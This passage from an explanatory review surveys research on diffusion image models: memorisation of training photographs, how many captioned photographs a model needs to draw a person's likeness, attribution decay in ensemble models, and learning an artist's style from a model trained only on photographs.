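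Kowalczuk and colleagues then looked for text embeddings that would make the pruned models reproduce the images again. Their search resembles textual inversion, but it adjusts all 77 vectors that the text encoder passes to the denoiser, or 59,136 numbers instead of 768. After 50 steps, it recovered 99% of the images from the models pruned with NeMo and 72% from the model pruned with Wanda. Pruning had mostly broken the link between the caption and the photograph, which remained in the weights.

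Many different embeddings can lead to the same memorised image. Kowalczuk and colleagues started 100 searches for one image from random points, and all succeeded. The resulting embeddings were further apart than the starting points. The denoiser's activations for these embeddings differed about as much as its activations for captions of different images. This helps explain why pruning fails, since pruning targets the weights that respond to one caption. When the researchers instead retrained the whole denoiser against many such embeddings, the recovery rate fell to 2%.

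Stable Diffusion can also keep reproducing a memorised photograph after the text prompt is removed. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) repeatedly added noise to a picture and used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove the noise. They first produced Lotz's portrait by prompting with her name, then continued with an empty prompt. The portrait was still there after 1,000 more rounds in four of five runs, whereas a picture that only loosely resembled a famous album cover changed within a few rounds. Each round kept some trace of the previous picture, but the denoiser had to restore the portrait's details without her name in the prompt.

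### Can an embedding force out any picture?

The embedding that Kowalczuk and colleagues adjust in their search contains more than three times as many numbers as the latent of the picture they are trying to produce, so in principle it could supply the whole picture. To check this, they ran the same search on images the model had not memorised.

At 50 steps, the search reproduced at most 2% of these images. At 1,000 steps, it almost perfectly reproduced all 100 photographs taken from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Memorised images took about 10 steps, pictures the model had previously generated took about 200, and the COCO photographs took about 500. Limiting the embeddings' overall size to the range possible for real prompts slowed the search but didn't stop it.

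Finding an embedding that reproduces a photograph therefore does not prove that the model memorised it. Better evidence is how quickly the search finds that embedding, compared with searches for images the model has not memorised.

The COCO test does not show that textual inversion can reproduce any given person's face. It adjusted 77 times as many numbers as textual inversion does, and each embedding had to reproduce only one photograph, whereas a useful likeness must work in new poses and settings. Kowalczuk and colleagues showed that the model had not memorised the COCO photographs, but not that the photographs were absent from Stable Diffusion's training set.

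### Trained on but not memorised

A model can train on a photograph without memorising it. Researchers can often tell that an image was in the training set because the model predicts the noise added to it unusually well. Nasr and colleagues used this test on small models trained on tiny pictures of objects and animals, and identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. But when they generated about a million pictures from models of this kind, they found copies of only 2.5% of the training images.

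Ma and colleagues developed a separate measure of memorisation. For a given image, they look for a range of starting noise from which the model reliably reproduces it. Ordinary starting noise has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for each number. If the noise that reproduces the image has means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_i^2-1\right).$$

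The score is zero if ordinary noise always produces the image, which would be extreme memorisation. It rises as the noise needed to produce the image becomes more unusual.

They applied the measure to a model trained on 6,000 portraits. Some held-out portraits scored lower than some training portraits, and the model could reproduce these held-out portraits almost identically from noise chosen for the purpose. As in the COCO test, a search with enough freedom can recover a picture that the model did not memorise. Such a copy of a person's portrait therefore does not prove by itself that the model trained on the photograph.

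### People with few photographs online

Most people don't have a portrait that appears on 100 websites. Nasr and colleagues came closest to testing rare photographs. They selected the 10,000 training images that CLIP rated least similar to the rest, and could not recover any of them from Stable Diffusion. They also tried 500 images on Imagen, a larger Google model, and recovered three, each of which had appeared only once in the training set. The risk that Stable Diffusion 1.4 will copy a photograph that appears only once in its training set is therefore probably low, but it could be higher for another model.

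The evidence is limited even for Stable Diffusion. The 10,000 images were unusual pictures of any kind, not a sample of private portraits. The method also required at least 10 near-identical results from 500 attempts, so it would have missed a photograph that the model reproduced only once or twice. Yarkoni and colleagues found some copies that appeared only once in their generated pictures.

Searches for copies also cannot detect a photograph that helped the model learn a person's face but was never reproduced. If several different photographs of someone are online, the model might generate recognisable new pictures of them without copying any of those photographs.

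## How many photographs a model needs before a name produces a face

Stable Diffusion 1 usually needs a few hundred training photographs of a person before it can draw a recognisable likeness from their name. This estimate comes from *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), which studied celebrities' faces and calls the required number of photographs the imitation threshold.

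To estimate how many photographs a model needs, Verma and colleagues compared different people within existing models. If a name with 50 training photographs doesn't produce the right face and a name with 5,000 does, the threshold probably lies somewhere in between. The most direct way to find one person's threshold would be to train copies of a model on different numbers of that person's photographs, but even an efficient search of the range up to 100,000 photographs would take about 17 copies and cost an estimated $10 million.

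### Counting photographs and measuring likeness

The study covered 400 celebrities and 400 politicians. Among the celebrities, the number of photographs in the LAION list used for Stable Diffusion 1 ranged from zero to about 362,000, for Donald Trump. The researchers counted each person's photographs by searching the captions for the name and then using face recognition to discard pictures of anyone else. On average, only 60% of the pictures whose captions named a person showed that person.

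To score each person's likeness, the study compared the 1,000 generated pictures with only the ten training photographs that matched best. Comparing the pictures with every training photograph would have understated the likeness. Samuel L. Jackson's training photographs, for example, vary widely in age, hair and beard, but the model almost always drew him middle-aged and bald.

To find the threshold, Verma and colleagues put the people in order of their photograph counts and looked for a jump in the scores. They used a standard change-point algorithm, which splits a sequence where its average shifts. If $s_i$ is the score of the $i$-th person and there is only one shift, the best split $m$ minimises

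$$\sum_{i\le m}\left(s_i-\bar s_{\text{low}}\right)^2+\sum_{i>m}\left(s_i-\bar s_{\text{high}}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar s_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{high}}$ are the average scores on either side. The photograph count at the split is the threshold. Where the algorithm found several shifts, they took the first.

Their estimates for faces appear below, next to those from the 2024 preprint, in which Verma and colleagues used a slightly different procedure.

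| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Celebrities (preprint) | Politicians (preprint) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Latent diffusion model trained on LAION-400M | 626 | 449 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 364 | 234 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 364 | 234 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 527 | 369 |

With artists' styles included, the published thresholds range from about 200 to 700 images, compared with 200 to 600 in the preprint. All of these thresholds are imprecise. When Verma and colleagues repeated the calculation on random subsets of the celebrities, the estimate for Stable Diffusion 1.1 varied by about 85 images in either direction, so the difference between 399 and 371 means little. They attribute the higher figures for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to its different text encoder.

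The thresholds don't rise in proportion to the size of the training data. The largest LAION list is about 15 times the size of the smallest, but the highest celebrity threshold is less than twice the lowest. In Stable Diffusion 1.1, 399 photographs are about one in every 5.8 million training images.

Human ratings broadly supported the threshold. In Verma and colleagues' study, half of the 40 celebrities were below it and half were above. If a rating of at least 3 out of 5 counts as a successful likeness, the threshold predicted the result in 82.5% of cases.

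Above the threshold, generated pictures do resemble the person, but less closely than two photographs of the same person resemble each other. When Verma and colleagues compared real photographs, the average similarity was at least 0.56 for pictures of the same person and at most 0.36 for pictures of different people. They therefore required a score of 0.46 before accepting that a training photograph showed the right person. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated pictures of politicians above the threshold averaged 0.26, so a typical one would have failed that test.

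### Can one person stand in for another?

This method works only if two people with the same number of photographs are about equally easy for the model to learn. Verma and colleagues checked this by comparing pairs of people whose photograph counts differed by less than ten. The average difference in score was 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. But positive and negative differences cancel out in this average, so it could be close to zero even if individual scores varied a lot. Many of the pairs also consisted of people with ten photographs or fewer, nearly all of whom score close to zero.

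Something other than the number of photographs could also explain the scores. To test for this, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten politicians who became well known only after its training data was collected. They mixed between 50 and 800 photographs of one politician with other LAION images, to a total of 10,000, and trained on each image once. The average score rose as follows:

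| Photographs of the politician | Average face similarity |
|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.21 |
| 250 | 0.26 |
| 400 | 0.29 |
| 700 | 0.36 |
| 800 | 0.34 |

With 250 photographs, the score reached 0.26, the average for politicians above the threshold. That number of photographs is close to the preprint's estimate of 234 for the same model. This result is the best evidence that the number of photographs itself matters, because the researchers controlled it directly.

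The match between 250 and 234 is less impressive than it looks. In the fine-tuning set, 250 photographs were one image in 40, but in the original training data they would have been about one in 9 million. The scores also rose gradually, with no jump at 250, so a different target score would have given a different threshold. With 100 photographs the likeness was weak but already scored well above zero, so a model may have learned a good deal about the face of someone below the threshold.

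Verma and colleagues also assumed that every photograph of a person contributes equally. They fine-tuned the model on 20 random selections of 400 photographs for each of five politicians, and the scores varied little between selections. But differences between individual photographs would largely average out in samples of that size. Their main results suggest that some photographs help more than others. Politicians appeared alone in about twice as many photographs, which may explain their lower threshold. Cacee Cobb had 706 photographs but appeared alone in only six, and her name produced a poor likeness. When several people share a picture, the caption doesn't indicate which face belongs to which name.

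### Photographs that a search by name misses

The actor Thandiwe Newton was the clearest exception. A search for her name found 172 photographs, far too few to meet the threshold, yet her generated pictures scored 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Most captions used another spelling, Thandie Newton, which added 12,177 photographs for a total of 12,349. The text encoder gives the two spellings very similar vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the rarer spelling can produce the face the model learned from the more common one.

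Most of the other celebrities with few counted photographs and high scores also had a second name. These exceptions therefore support the threshold, but they also show that searching captions for one name can badly undercount a person's photographs. A developer who deleted every picture captioned "Thandiwe Newton" would have removed about 1% of her photographs.

Captions can also leave out the person's name. Verma and colleagues looked for the faces of ten very famous people in 100,000 random LAION images, and 114 of the 120 faces they found had captions that did not name the person. They concluded that they had missed very little, because unnamed pictures of any one person made up at most 0.051% of the sample. But the accuracy of a count depends on the share of that person's own pictures that are unnamed, which is much higher.

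The true share is uncertain. Verma and colleagues' main count implies that a sample of this size should contain about 16 captioned photographs of Trump, but the check found none, so it may have missed some names. Face recognition may also have matched some strangers. A count of zero doesn't prove that a person is absent from the training set. A photograph without a name in its caption can still teach the denoiser what the face looks like, though it can't teach the model which name goes with it.

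### Invented faces for unfamiliar names

Counting photographs requires access to the training data, which most companies don't publish. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one can tell from the generated pictures alone that a model has learned someone's face. It uses 1,269 names from English Wikipedia, from world-famous people to obscure ones, with page views as a measure of fame. It pairs each name with a similar made-up one that belongs to no public figure on its list, such as "Jolie Fuster" for "Jodie Foster".

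They generated four pictures from every name, each from different noise. If the model has learned the person's face, the four pictures should show the same face, and otherwise the face should vary with the noise. They measured this variation as

$$\delta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|e_i-\bar e\|^2,$$

where $e_i$ is the face-recognition vector of picture $i$, scaled to length one, $\bar e$ is the average of these vectors and $k$ is the number of pictures. For four pictures this equals $0.75(1-c)$, where $c$ is the average similarity between two of the faces. Four identical faces would score zero. The altered names averaged 0.58 in SDXL, which corresponds to a similarity of only about 0.23 between faces generated from the same name.

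A second measure compares the average face generated for a name with the average faces for other names. Unfamiliar names tend to produce the same few generic faces, while a face the model learned from photographs should appear only for that person's name.

Alper and colleagues used both measures to separate real names from altered ones. The table gives the probability that the test ranks a random real name above a random altered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

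| Model | All names | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SDXL | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux.1 Dev | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux.1 Schnell | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For the least famous 10%, the results were between 0.41 and 0.56, about as good as guessing. The models apparently treated these people's names much like invented ones. Results were better for the rest of the less famous half, so a model can learn the face of someone who isn't a star. But everyone in the study has a Wikipedia page, and most private individuals probably have fewer captioned photographs online than even the least famous of them.

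SDXL produced better likenesses than Flux. With the actor Casey Wilson, for example, the two SDXL models scored above 0.37 and the two Flux models below 0.07. Users have speculated that Flux's developers removed names from the training captions or replaced the captions with automatically generated descriptions. If so, Flux may have trained on many photographs of celebrities without learning their names. All four models date from before 2025, and Alper and colleagues did not test the newest image generators.

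The method is more reliable for groups of names than for a single person. In SDXL, where it worked best, the two measures explained 58% of the variation in how closely the generated faces matched a real photograph, compared with 33% to 44% in the other models. SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 Schnell, which are built for speed, produce less varied pictures, so a consistent face from them is weaker evidence. The face-recognition scores also agreed less well with human judgement for Black people (a correlation of 0.44) and Asian people (0.36) than for White people (0.74).

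A model produces a convincing face for an unfamiliar name because it learned to turn captions into plausible pictures and has no representation of "no such person". It draws someone who fits what the name suggests, and the random noise determines the other features. Alper and colleagues showed this by blending several SDXL faces for each of several names, such as "Gertrude Schwartz" and "Mehmet Demir". Each blend had an apparent age, sex and ethnicity that reflected the model's associations with the name.

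Such a face is invented even when it matches the person's demographic group, because millions of people may fit the same hints. A realistic portrait generated from a neighbour's name does not show whether the neighbour's photographs were in the training set. It could still do harm if other people believe it shows the neighbour.

### Describing a face instead of naming it

Shi, Zhang and Shan (2024), in *Anonymization Prompt Learning for Facial Privacy-Preserving Text-to-Image Generation*, say that listing a celebrity's features without the name almost never produces the celebrity's face, even if the model has learned it. They needed descriptions for a safeguard that makes a model draw a similar-looking stranger whenever a prompt names a real person. The safeguard is a set of learned vectors placed in front of every prompt.

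They make their remark about descriptions in passing and don't measure it, but one of their experiments indirectly supports it. In one version, they trained the safeguard only to make a name produce what the matching description would produce. The resulting faces had an average similarity of about 0.05 to the named person, compared with about 0.30 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the safeguard.

The descriptions were short, which limits what this result can show. Emma Stone's, for instance, was "A female American actor, green eyes, vibrant smile", which fits many people. A longer description of a more distinctive face might produce a better likeness.

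Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, claims to have generated Marilyn Monroe's face in Stable Diffusion 1.5 without using her name or any photographs of her. The prompts described her hair, her beauty mark and 1950s Hollywood glamour. Fraser judged that 9 of the first 111 pictures (8%) came close to her likeness, then fine-tuned the model on the pictures that looked most like her and repeated the process. The share of successful pictures rose to about 70% in the third round and fell to 53% in the fourth.

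Only the 8% figure measures what a description can do by itself. In the later rounds, someone who knew what Monroe looked like chose the training pictures, and each choice added information about her face. Similarly, when a witness picks the closest of several police sketches, the likeness comes from the witness's memory even though no photograph is used.

It is also unclear how closely the pictures resembled Monroe, because Fraser used face recognition to compare the generated faces only with one another, not with photographs of her. The scores can therefore show that the model produced a consistent face, but not that the face was hers. Platinum curls, red lips and a beauty mark can suggest Monroe even on a woman with quite different features.

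The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Shi and colleagues used brief descriptions of 100 public figures, while Fraser tested only Monroe, whose style is exceptionally recognisable, and still failed in 92% of the first attempts. A description probably fails for nearly everyone but occasionally produces a close likeness of someone as recognisable as Monroe. The main disagreement is over Fraser's explanation that the descriptions led to a face the model had memorised. A model that had never trained on Monroe might also produce a blonde 1950s film star who resembles her. Running the same prompts on such a model would help decide between these explanations, but Fraser tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5.

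### From names to learned embeddings

The imitation threshold measures how many captioned photographs a model needs to connect a name with a face. A learned embedding doesn't depend on that connection. In their preprint, Verma and colleagues distinguish their question from methods that fit a model to a few pictures of one person. If a person has 50 photographs in LAION, a prompt containing only their name probably won't reproduce their likeness, but the threshold is not evidence that an embedding would also fail.

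The number of photographs of a person in the training set also isn't comparable to the number used to fit an embedding. During training, a few hundred photographs of one person are scattered among billions of other images. Fitting an embedding repeatedly uses the same three to five photographs and adjusts the embedding only to reproduce their subject.

Shi and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much reference photographs can improve a likeness. They used DreamBooth to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on photographs of 50 other people, and the average similarity reached 0.53, compared with about 0.30 for celebrities' names alone. A learned embedding might not do as well, and the model may already have trained on pictures of some of the 50 people. Still, the comparison shows that a model can draw a closer likeness than a name alone produces.

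The model may also have trained on the faces of people below the threshold. Someone with 150 captioned photographs in the training set falls below it, but the denoiser has trained on their face at least 150 times, and a learned embedding could use that training. A successful embedding of that person therefore doesn't show that the model can reproduce a face it hasn't trained on.

The 28 celebrities in Verma and colleagues' study for whom the search found no photographs are better candidates for a test. Their photographs could still be in the training set with another name or no name in the caption. Researchers would have to rule this out by searching the training images by face before treating an embedding of one of these celebrities as evidence about a person absent from the training set.

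## Models trained without a given person's photographs

A search of the training data can miss some of a person's photographs. Deliberately leaving them out is a more reliable test, but an ordinary model has to be retrained from scratch for each person. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) avoided this retraining and measured how much generated faces change without any of one person's photographs in the training data.

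### Switching off the parts that saw a person

Dai and Gifford replace the single denoiser with an ensemble of about two dozen, which they train separately on different selections of the data. At each step, every part of the ensemble estimates the noise, and the ensemble uses the average:

$$\hat\epsilon(z_t,t)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\epsilon_i(z_t,t),$$

where $A$ is the set of parts that are switched on. To remove a person, they switch off every part that trained on that person's photographs. The remaining parts never saw them.

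The data must be divided so that removing one person doesn't remove anyone else. Dai and Gifford give each person a code of zeros and ones, with one digit for each part. A part trains on someone's photographs only if their code has a one in that position. Suppose there are four parts and six people, and every code has two ones:

| Person | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
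| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eva | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Femi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing Ana means switching off parts 1 and 2. The other five people still contribute, because part 3 trained on Ben, Dev and Femi, and part 4 on Chloe, Eva and Femi. This works for any of the six people. Every code has the same number of ones and no two people share a code, so switching off one person's parts never removes anyone else completely.

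The number of codes grows quickly with the number of parts. Four parts are enough for six people, while 22 parts with 11 ones in each code are enough for 705,432. Dai and Gifford's preprint *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) describes ensembles of 22 parts that cover 8,192 celebrities, whereas retraining would have required a separate model for each celebrity.

The removal also leaves the remaining people with unequal weight. In the example, Femi's photographs influence both remaining parts, while everyone else's influence only one. In an earlier paper, *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), Dai and Gifford proved that keeping the weights equal would take at least as many parts as people. Averaging fewer parts can also change the picture by itself. In a seven-part model of handwritten digits, removing one digit's training images turned pictures of other digits into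 a different digit 43% of the time. This effect should be smaller in larger ensembles, but it can make a person's influence look larger than it is.

The ensemble's parts also share an autoencoder, which the code doesn't cover. Some of the face models used Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which may have been trained on photographs of the same celebrities. For others, Dai and Gifford trained a small autoencoder on a separate set of celebrity portraits.

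### Attribution decay

To measure how much a generated picture depends on any one person, Dai and Gifford first generate it with the whole ensemble. They then remove each person in turn and generate the picture again from the same noise. If $y$ is the original picture, $y_{-i}$ the version without person $i$, and $d$ a measure of the difference between two pictures, the counterfactual radius is

$$R(y)=\max_i\, d(y,\,y_{-i}).$$

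The radius is the largest change that removing any one person can cause. If removing Ana changes the picture by 2 units, Ben by 9 and everyone else by less than 3, the radius is 9, and the picture depends on Ben more than on anyone else. A radius close to zero means the picture would have looked much the same no matter which one person was removed.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, small photographs of objects, artworks and the celebrity portraits in CelebA. In 16 ensembles, they removed one image at a time. In six, they removed every photograph of one person, and in the other two, every work by one artist. For each ensemble, they calculated the radius of 25 to 100 generated pictures, using pixel differences and differences in content measured with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

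The average radius fell roughly as a power law as the training set grew, a pattern Dai and Gifford call attribution decay. On logarithmic scales, the number of training images explained 85% of the variation in the radius by the pixel measure and 59% by the content measure. The radius also fell when they looked only at the six ensembles from which they removed whole people.

They then varied the conditions to see whether something else could explain the decline:

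| Condition | Images | Training set sizes |
|---|---|---:|
| Models retrained from scratch instead of switching off parts | Handwritten digits | 256 and 1,024 |
| Models that take text prompts | CelebA portraits | 712 to 162,770 |
| Models that take a class label | Handwritten digits | 256 to 8,192 |
| The same share of the data removed each time | Handwritten digits | 256 to 8,192 |
| Each image used equally often in training | CelebA portraits | 10,627 and 162,770 |

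The radius fell in every case, and again when Dai and Gifford repeated the three checks with small pictures of clothing instead of digits. The first check on digits required 1,282 separate models, one trained on each full set and one for each of the 1,280 possible omissions. These results are good evidence that the ensemble method didn't create the effect, although the pictures were simple and the training sets small.

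The check that removes a constant share of the data matters most for faces. In the 2024 preprint, the small face sets contained 512 celebrities and the large ones 8,192, so removing one person took away about 0.2% of the people in a small set but only 0.012% in a large one. This difference could explain some of the decline for faces. The results for digits and clothing suggest that it doesn't explain all of it, but Dai and Gifford did not run the constant-share check with faces.

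The radius fell but rarely reached zero. Dai and Gifford found a radius of zero, meaning a completely unchanged picture, only in a model of digits whose pixels were either black or white, and there for only 14 of 3,731 pictures. In the preprint, they extrapolated the trend to 100 million images, about 600 times as many as in their largest training set, and predicted changes too small to see. Commercial models train on up to about a billion images.

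Dai and Gifford suspect that the cause is redundancy, though they did not test this. If many training images contain the same useful features, removing any one image has little effect on the model. Removing duplicates from the training set could then make pictures easier to trace to a source, even though it reduces copying.

### When the closest photograph is not the cause

People often try to trace a generated picture to its source by finding the training image it most resembles. Dai and Gifford tested this method by removing the supposed source from the training data, generating the picture again, and searching the full collection, including the removed images, for its closest match. If the closest match still belongs to the removed source, that source can't have been necessary for the resemblance.

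Some matches change for unrelated reasons, so they also repeated the search after removing a random source. If $p_1$ is the share of matches that stay the same after removing the supposed source, and $p_2$ the share that stay the same after removing a random one, the false attribution rate is

$$\text{FAR}=\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

For example, if 60% of matches survive removing the supposed source and 80% survive removing a random one, about three in four attributions were wrong (0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75). The formula assumes the unrelated changes happen independently of whether the attribution is correct, which is only roughly true.

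The rate was higher for larger training sets. A model trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works from the training set changed the picture considerably. A model trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture closest to an Italian view by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works hardly changed it.

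For portraits, each false attribution means that the closest match to a model's picture was a photograph of someone the model had never trained on. This is the study's best evidence that a model can produce a likeness of an absent person, but it isn't strong. The closest photograph may still look little like the picture. Two portraits can also match in pixels because they share a pose and background, or in content because both show a smiling woman with long hair. Dai and Gifford did not use face recognition, so their results don't show whether the pictures looked like the same person.

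### Does the omitted person's likeness survive?

News reports made stronger claims than the study. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* said that removing an artist's work from the training data leaves the output the same, even if that output looks exactly like the artist's work. MIT News' *Does generative AI actually copy artists?*, a summary of a Fast Company article, said the researchers had found that models can replicate an artist's style even when the artist's work is missing from the data. If the same were true of people, a model could still draw someone after all their photographs were removed from its training data.

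Dai and Gifford tested whether the faces the model happened to generate depended on anyone in the training set. They did not ask the model to draw the person they had removed, so the study doesn't show whether it could reproduce that person's likeness. A typical generated face shows nobody in particular, so it's unsurprising that removing one person's photographs from the training set leaves it unchanged.

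Suppose the full model produces a recognisable picture of Ana once in 10,000 pictures, and never does so after her photographs are removed from the training set. A test of 100 random pictures has a 99% chance of including none of Ana, so it would probably show very little change even though the removal had eliminated her likeness completely. Dai and Gifford noted in their 2023 paper that comparing individual pictures doesn't show how the overall range of outputs changes.

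In the digit experiments, removing every image of one digit made the ensemble produce that digit much less often. In the 2024 preprint, retraining models from scratch without the digit reduced how often it appeared by a similar amount. But a digit isn't a perfect comparison for a person, because a model trained without one person's photographs can still learn from thousands of other faces with similar eyes, noses and jaws, while a model trained without any 8s has no similar 8s to learn from.

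Redundancy can also come from other images of the same subject. In Yavuz's *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images* (2026), Dai considers what would happen if a developer removed all of David Hockney's paintings from the training data. A model might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if traces of it remained, and Yavuz gives parodies and partial views as examples. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* makes the same point about famous artworks and adds that a model can't render a specific painting it has no information about.

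A film star's likeness may remain in a training set after the photographs labelled with their name are removed, through posters, cartoons, impersonators and photographs without the name. Someone with three holiday pictures online has few such other traces. If a model trained without those pictures can still draw that person, the likeness must come from what the model learned about faces in general, together with a learned embedding or some other description of the person.

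The ensemble would be well suited to testing whether an embedding can reproduce a person's likeness without that person's images in the training set. Researchers could switch off every part trained on Ana's photographs, fit an embedding to new photographs of her, and use face recognition to compare the resulting faces with those from the full ensemble. The difference could show how much her training photographs contributed. Dai and Gifford did not run this test.

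*GUDA* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to study the removal of a whole group of images. It starts from one trained model and makes a separate copy for each group, using unlearning to reduce that group's influence. It then compares how well the original model and each copy account for a generated picture. The measure is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower limit on the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to an image. For a picture $x$ and group $k$, the comparison is

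$$\text{ELBO}_{\text{full}}(x)-\text{ELBO}_{\text{without }k}(x).$$

A large positive difference suggests that the picture depends on the group. Measuring this difference for a generated portrait of Ana, with all of her photographs as the group, would come closer to testing her likeness than the counterfactual radius of a random face does. However, unlearning only approximates retraining without her, and any trace of her left in the copy would make her photographs seem less important than they are. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, consider existing attribution methods too unreliable for practical use.

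### Does a larger training set protect privacy?

Dai and Gifford argue that attribution decay gives models a natural privacy property. In their experiments, generated pictures of people often didn't depend on any one person in the training data, "effectively preserving their privacy" if the training set was large enough. As a safeguard, they also suggest generating pictures until one has a small enough counterfactual radius and releasing only that one.

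If a picture would have looked the same without Ana's photographs, it reveals little or nothing that the model learned only from them. It may still resemble her by coincidence, which the safeguard wouldn't detect because it doesn't compare faces. A small radius for random pictures also doesn't prevent someone from deliberately producing her likeness with a learned embedding. The safeguard requires a model built as an ensemble, so it can't be applied to Stable Diffusion as released.

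The paper adds that its results describe average behaviour, and that even a very large model can sometimes produce a picture that depends on one source. It cites the extraction of near-identical training images from Stable Diffusion and puts the rate at about one in a million. This rate seems to come from counting each of the 109 recovered photographs once. But each had to appear at least ten times among the 175 million generated pictures, so copies made up at least one in 160,000. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, because the search used the captions most likely to cause copying.

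An average rate means little to someone whose portrait the model has memorised, such as Ann Graham Lotz.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, commented on the study in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). He said that reliable attribution would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence, but that the study gives reason to think "attribution will fail for interesting models", in which case courts and engineers would need other ways to identify copying. His comment concerns copyright, but a generated portrait that looks like Ana raises the same problem, since the resemblance could come from training, an embedding or chance.

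### Separate training sets, nearly the same faces

Another experiment withheld much more than one person's photographs from each network. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) removed near-duplicates from the CelebA portraits, shrank the rest to 80 by 80 pixels, and trained pairs of networks on sets with no photographs in common. They gave both networks in a pair the same starting noise and compared the resulting faces.

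With 1 to 100 portraits in each set, each network copied its own training images, so the two networks produced different faces. With 1,000, the generated faces still resembled particular training portraits but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled their closest training images. At that size, each network also removed noise from new portraits as well as from those it had trained on.

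The number of training images needed for two networks to produce almost the same pictures depends on the pictures and the network. For pictures of bedrooms shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, 20,000 images in each training set were enough. Larger pictures required more, though the number did not rise in proportion to picture size.

The two networks didn't agree perfectly even with 100,000 portraits. In one example, they followed similar paths for about half the denoising process and then produced different faces. Such differences matter for a likeness because a small change to the eyes or mouth can make a face look like someone else's, even when most of the picture stays the same.

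Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to the networks' built-in bias toward smooth patterns that follow the outlines in a picture. When they scrambled the pixels of every portrait in the same way, a network trained on the results was much worse at removing noise. Marion and Wu see such effects of network design as complementing explanations based on the training process.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe dividing the photographs in CelebA, not the people, into two equal sets. The dataset has about 20 photographs of each celebrity. If the division was random, the chance that all 20 photographs of a given person ended up in the same set was about one in 500,000, so both networks had probably trained on nearly everyone in it. The result shows that a network can learn to draw faces without particular photographs, but it doesn't show that a network can draw people it has never seen.

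Dai and Gifford did remove whole people, and typical faces changed less as the training set grew. The two studies suggest that a denoiser trained without Ana could be very similar to one trained with her. An embedding that can produce her likeness in one might then work almost as well in the other. But this inference rests on small models and typical faces. It also doesn't extend to her name, which a model can't connect with her face without captioned pictures of her or something close to them.

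### A painter's style in a model trained on photographs

In *Opt-In Art* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether a model can learn something missing from its training data using only a few examples. They trained a model almost entirely on photographs, then adapted it to the styles of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings for each.

Filtering a large photograph collection by caption and content to remove art left 9.1 million training images. In a hand-checked sample of 10,000, about 0.7% still contained some kind of art, mostly sculptures and logos, but there were no paintings. Given the sample size, up to about 0.03% of the full set, or roughly 2,700 images, could still have been paintings. By comparison, Ren and colleagues estimate that about a third of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contained artwork.

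They trained the autoencoder and the denoiser from scratch. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with BERT, which was trained on text alone, because CLIP's could have brought in visual knowledge of art.

The adaptation changed the denoiser's weights using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ in place and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W'=W+BA.$$

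If $W$ is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and the adapter has rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so the adapter learns 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Ren and colleagues put adapters only in the second half of the U-Net, which turns its compressed representation back into a full-size one. They trained each adapter to reproduce paintings whose captions ended with a made-up style name. A second term in the loss penalised any change to pictures whose prompts didn't include that name. Rank 1 was enough, and in one test it captured style better than rank 64.

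The adapted model scored 0.34 on style similarity, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artists' names. People also chose the adapted model's pictures as the better match for an artist's style 76% of the time. The comparison is unequal because the adapted model had just trained on the reference paintings, while Stable Diffusion received only a name. StyleAligned transfers style from an example without changing any weights. When it ran on Stable Diffusion, people chose the adapted model over it only 31.5% of the time. But its style score fell from 0.47 on Stable Diffusion to 0.22 on the photograph-only model, which suggests that it relied on what Stable Diffusion had already learned about art.

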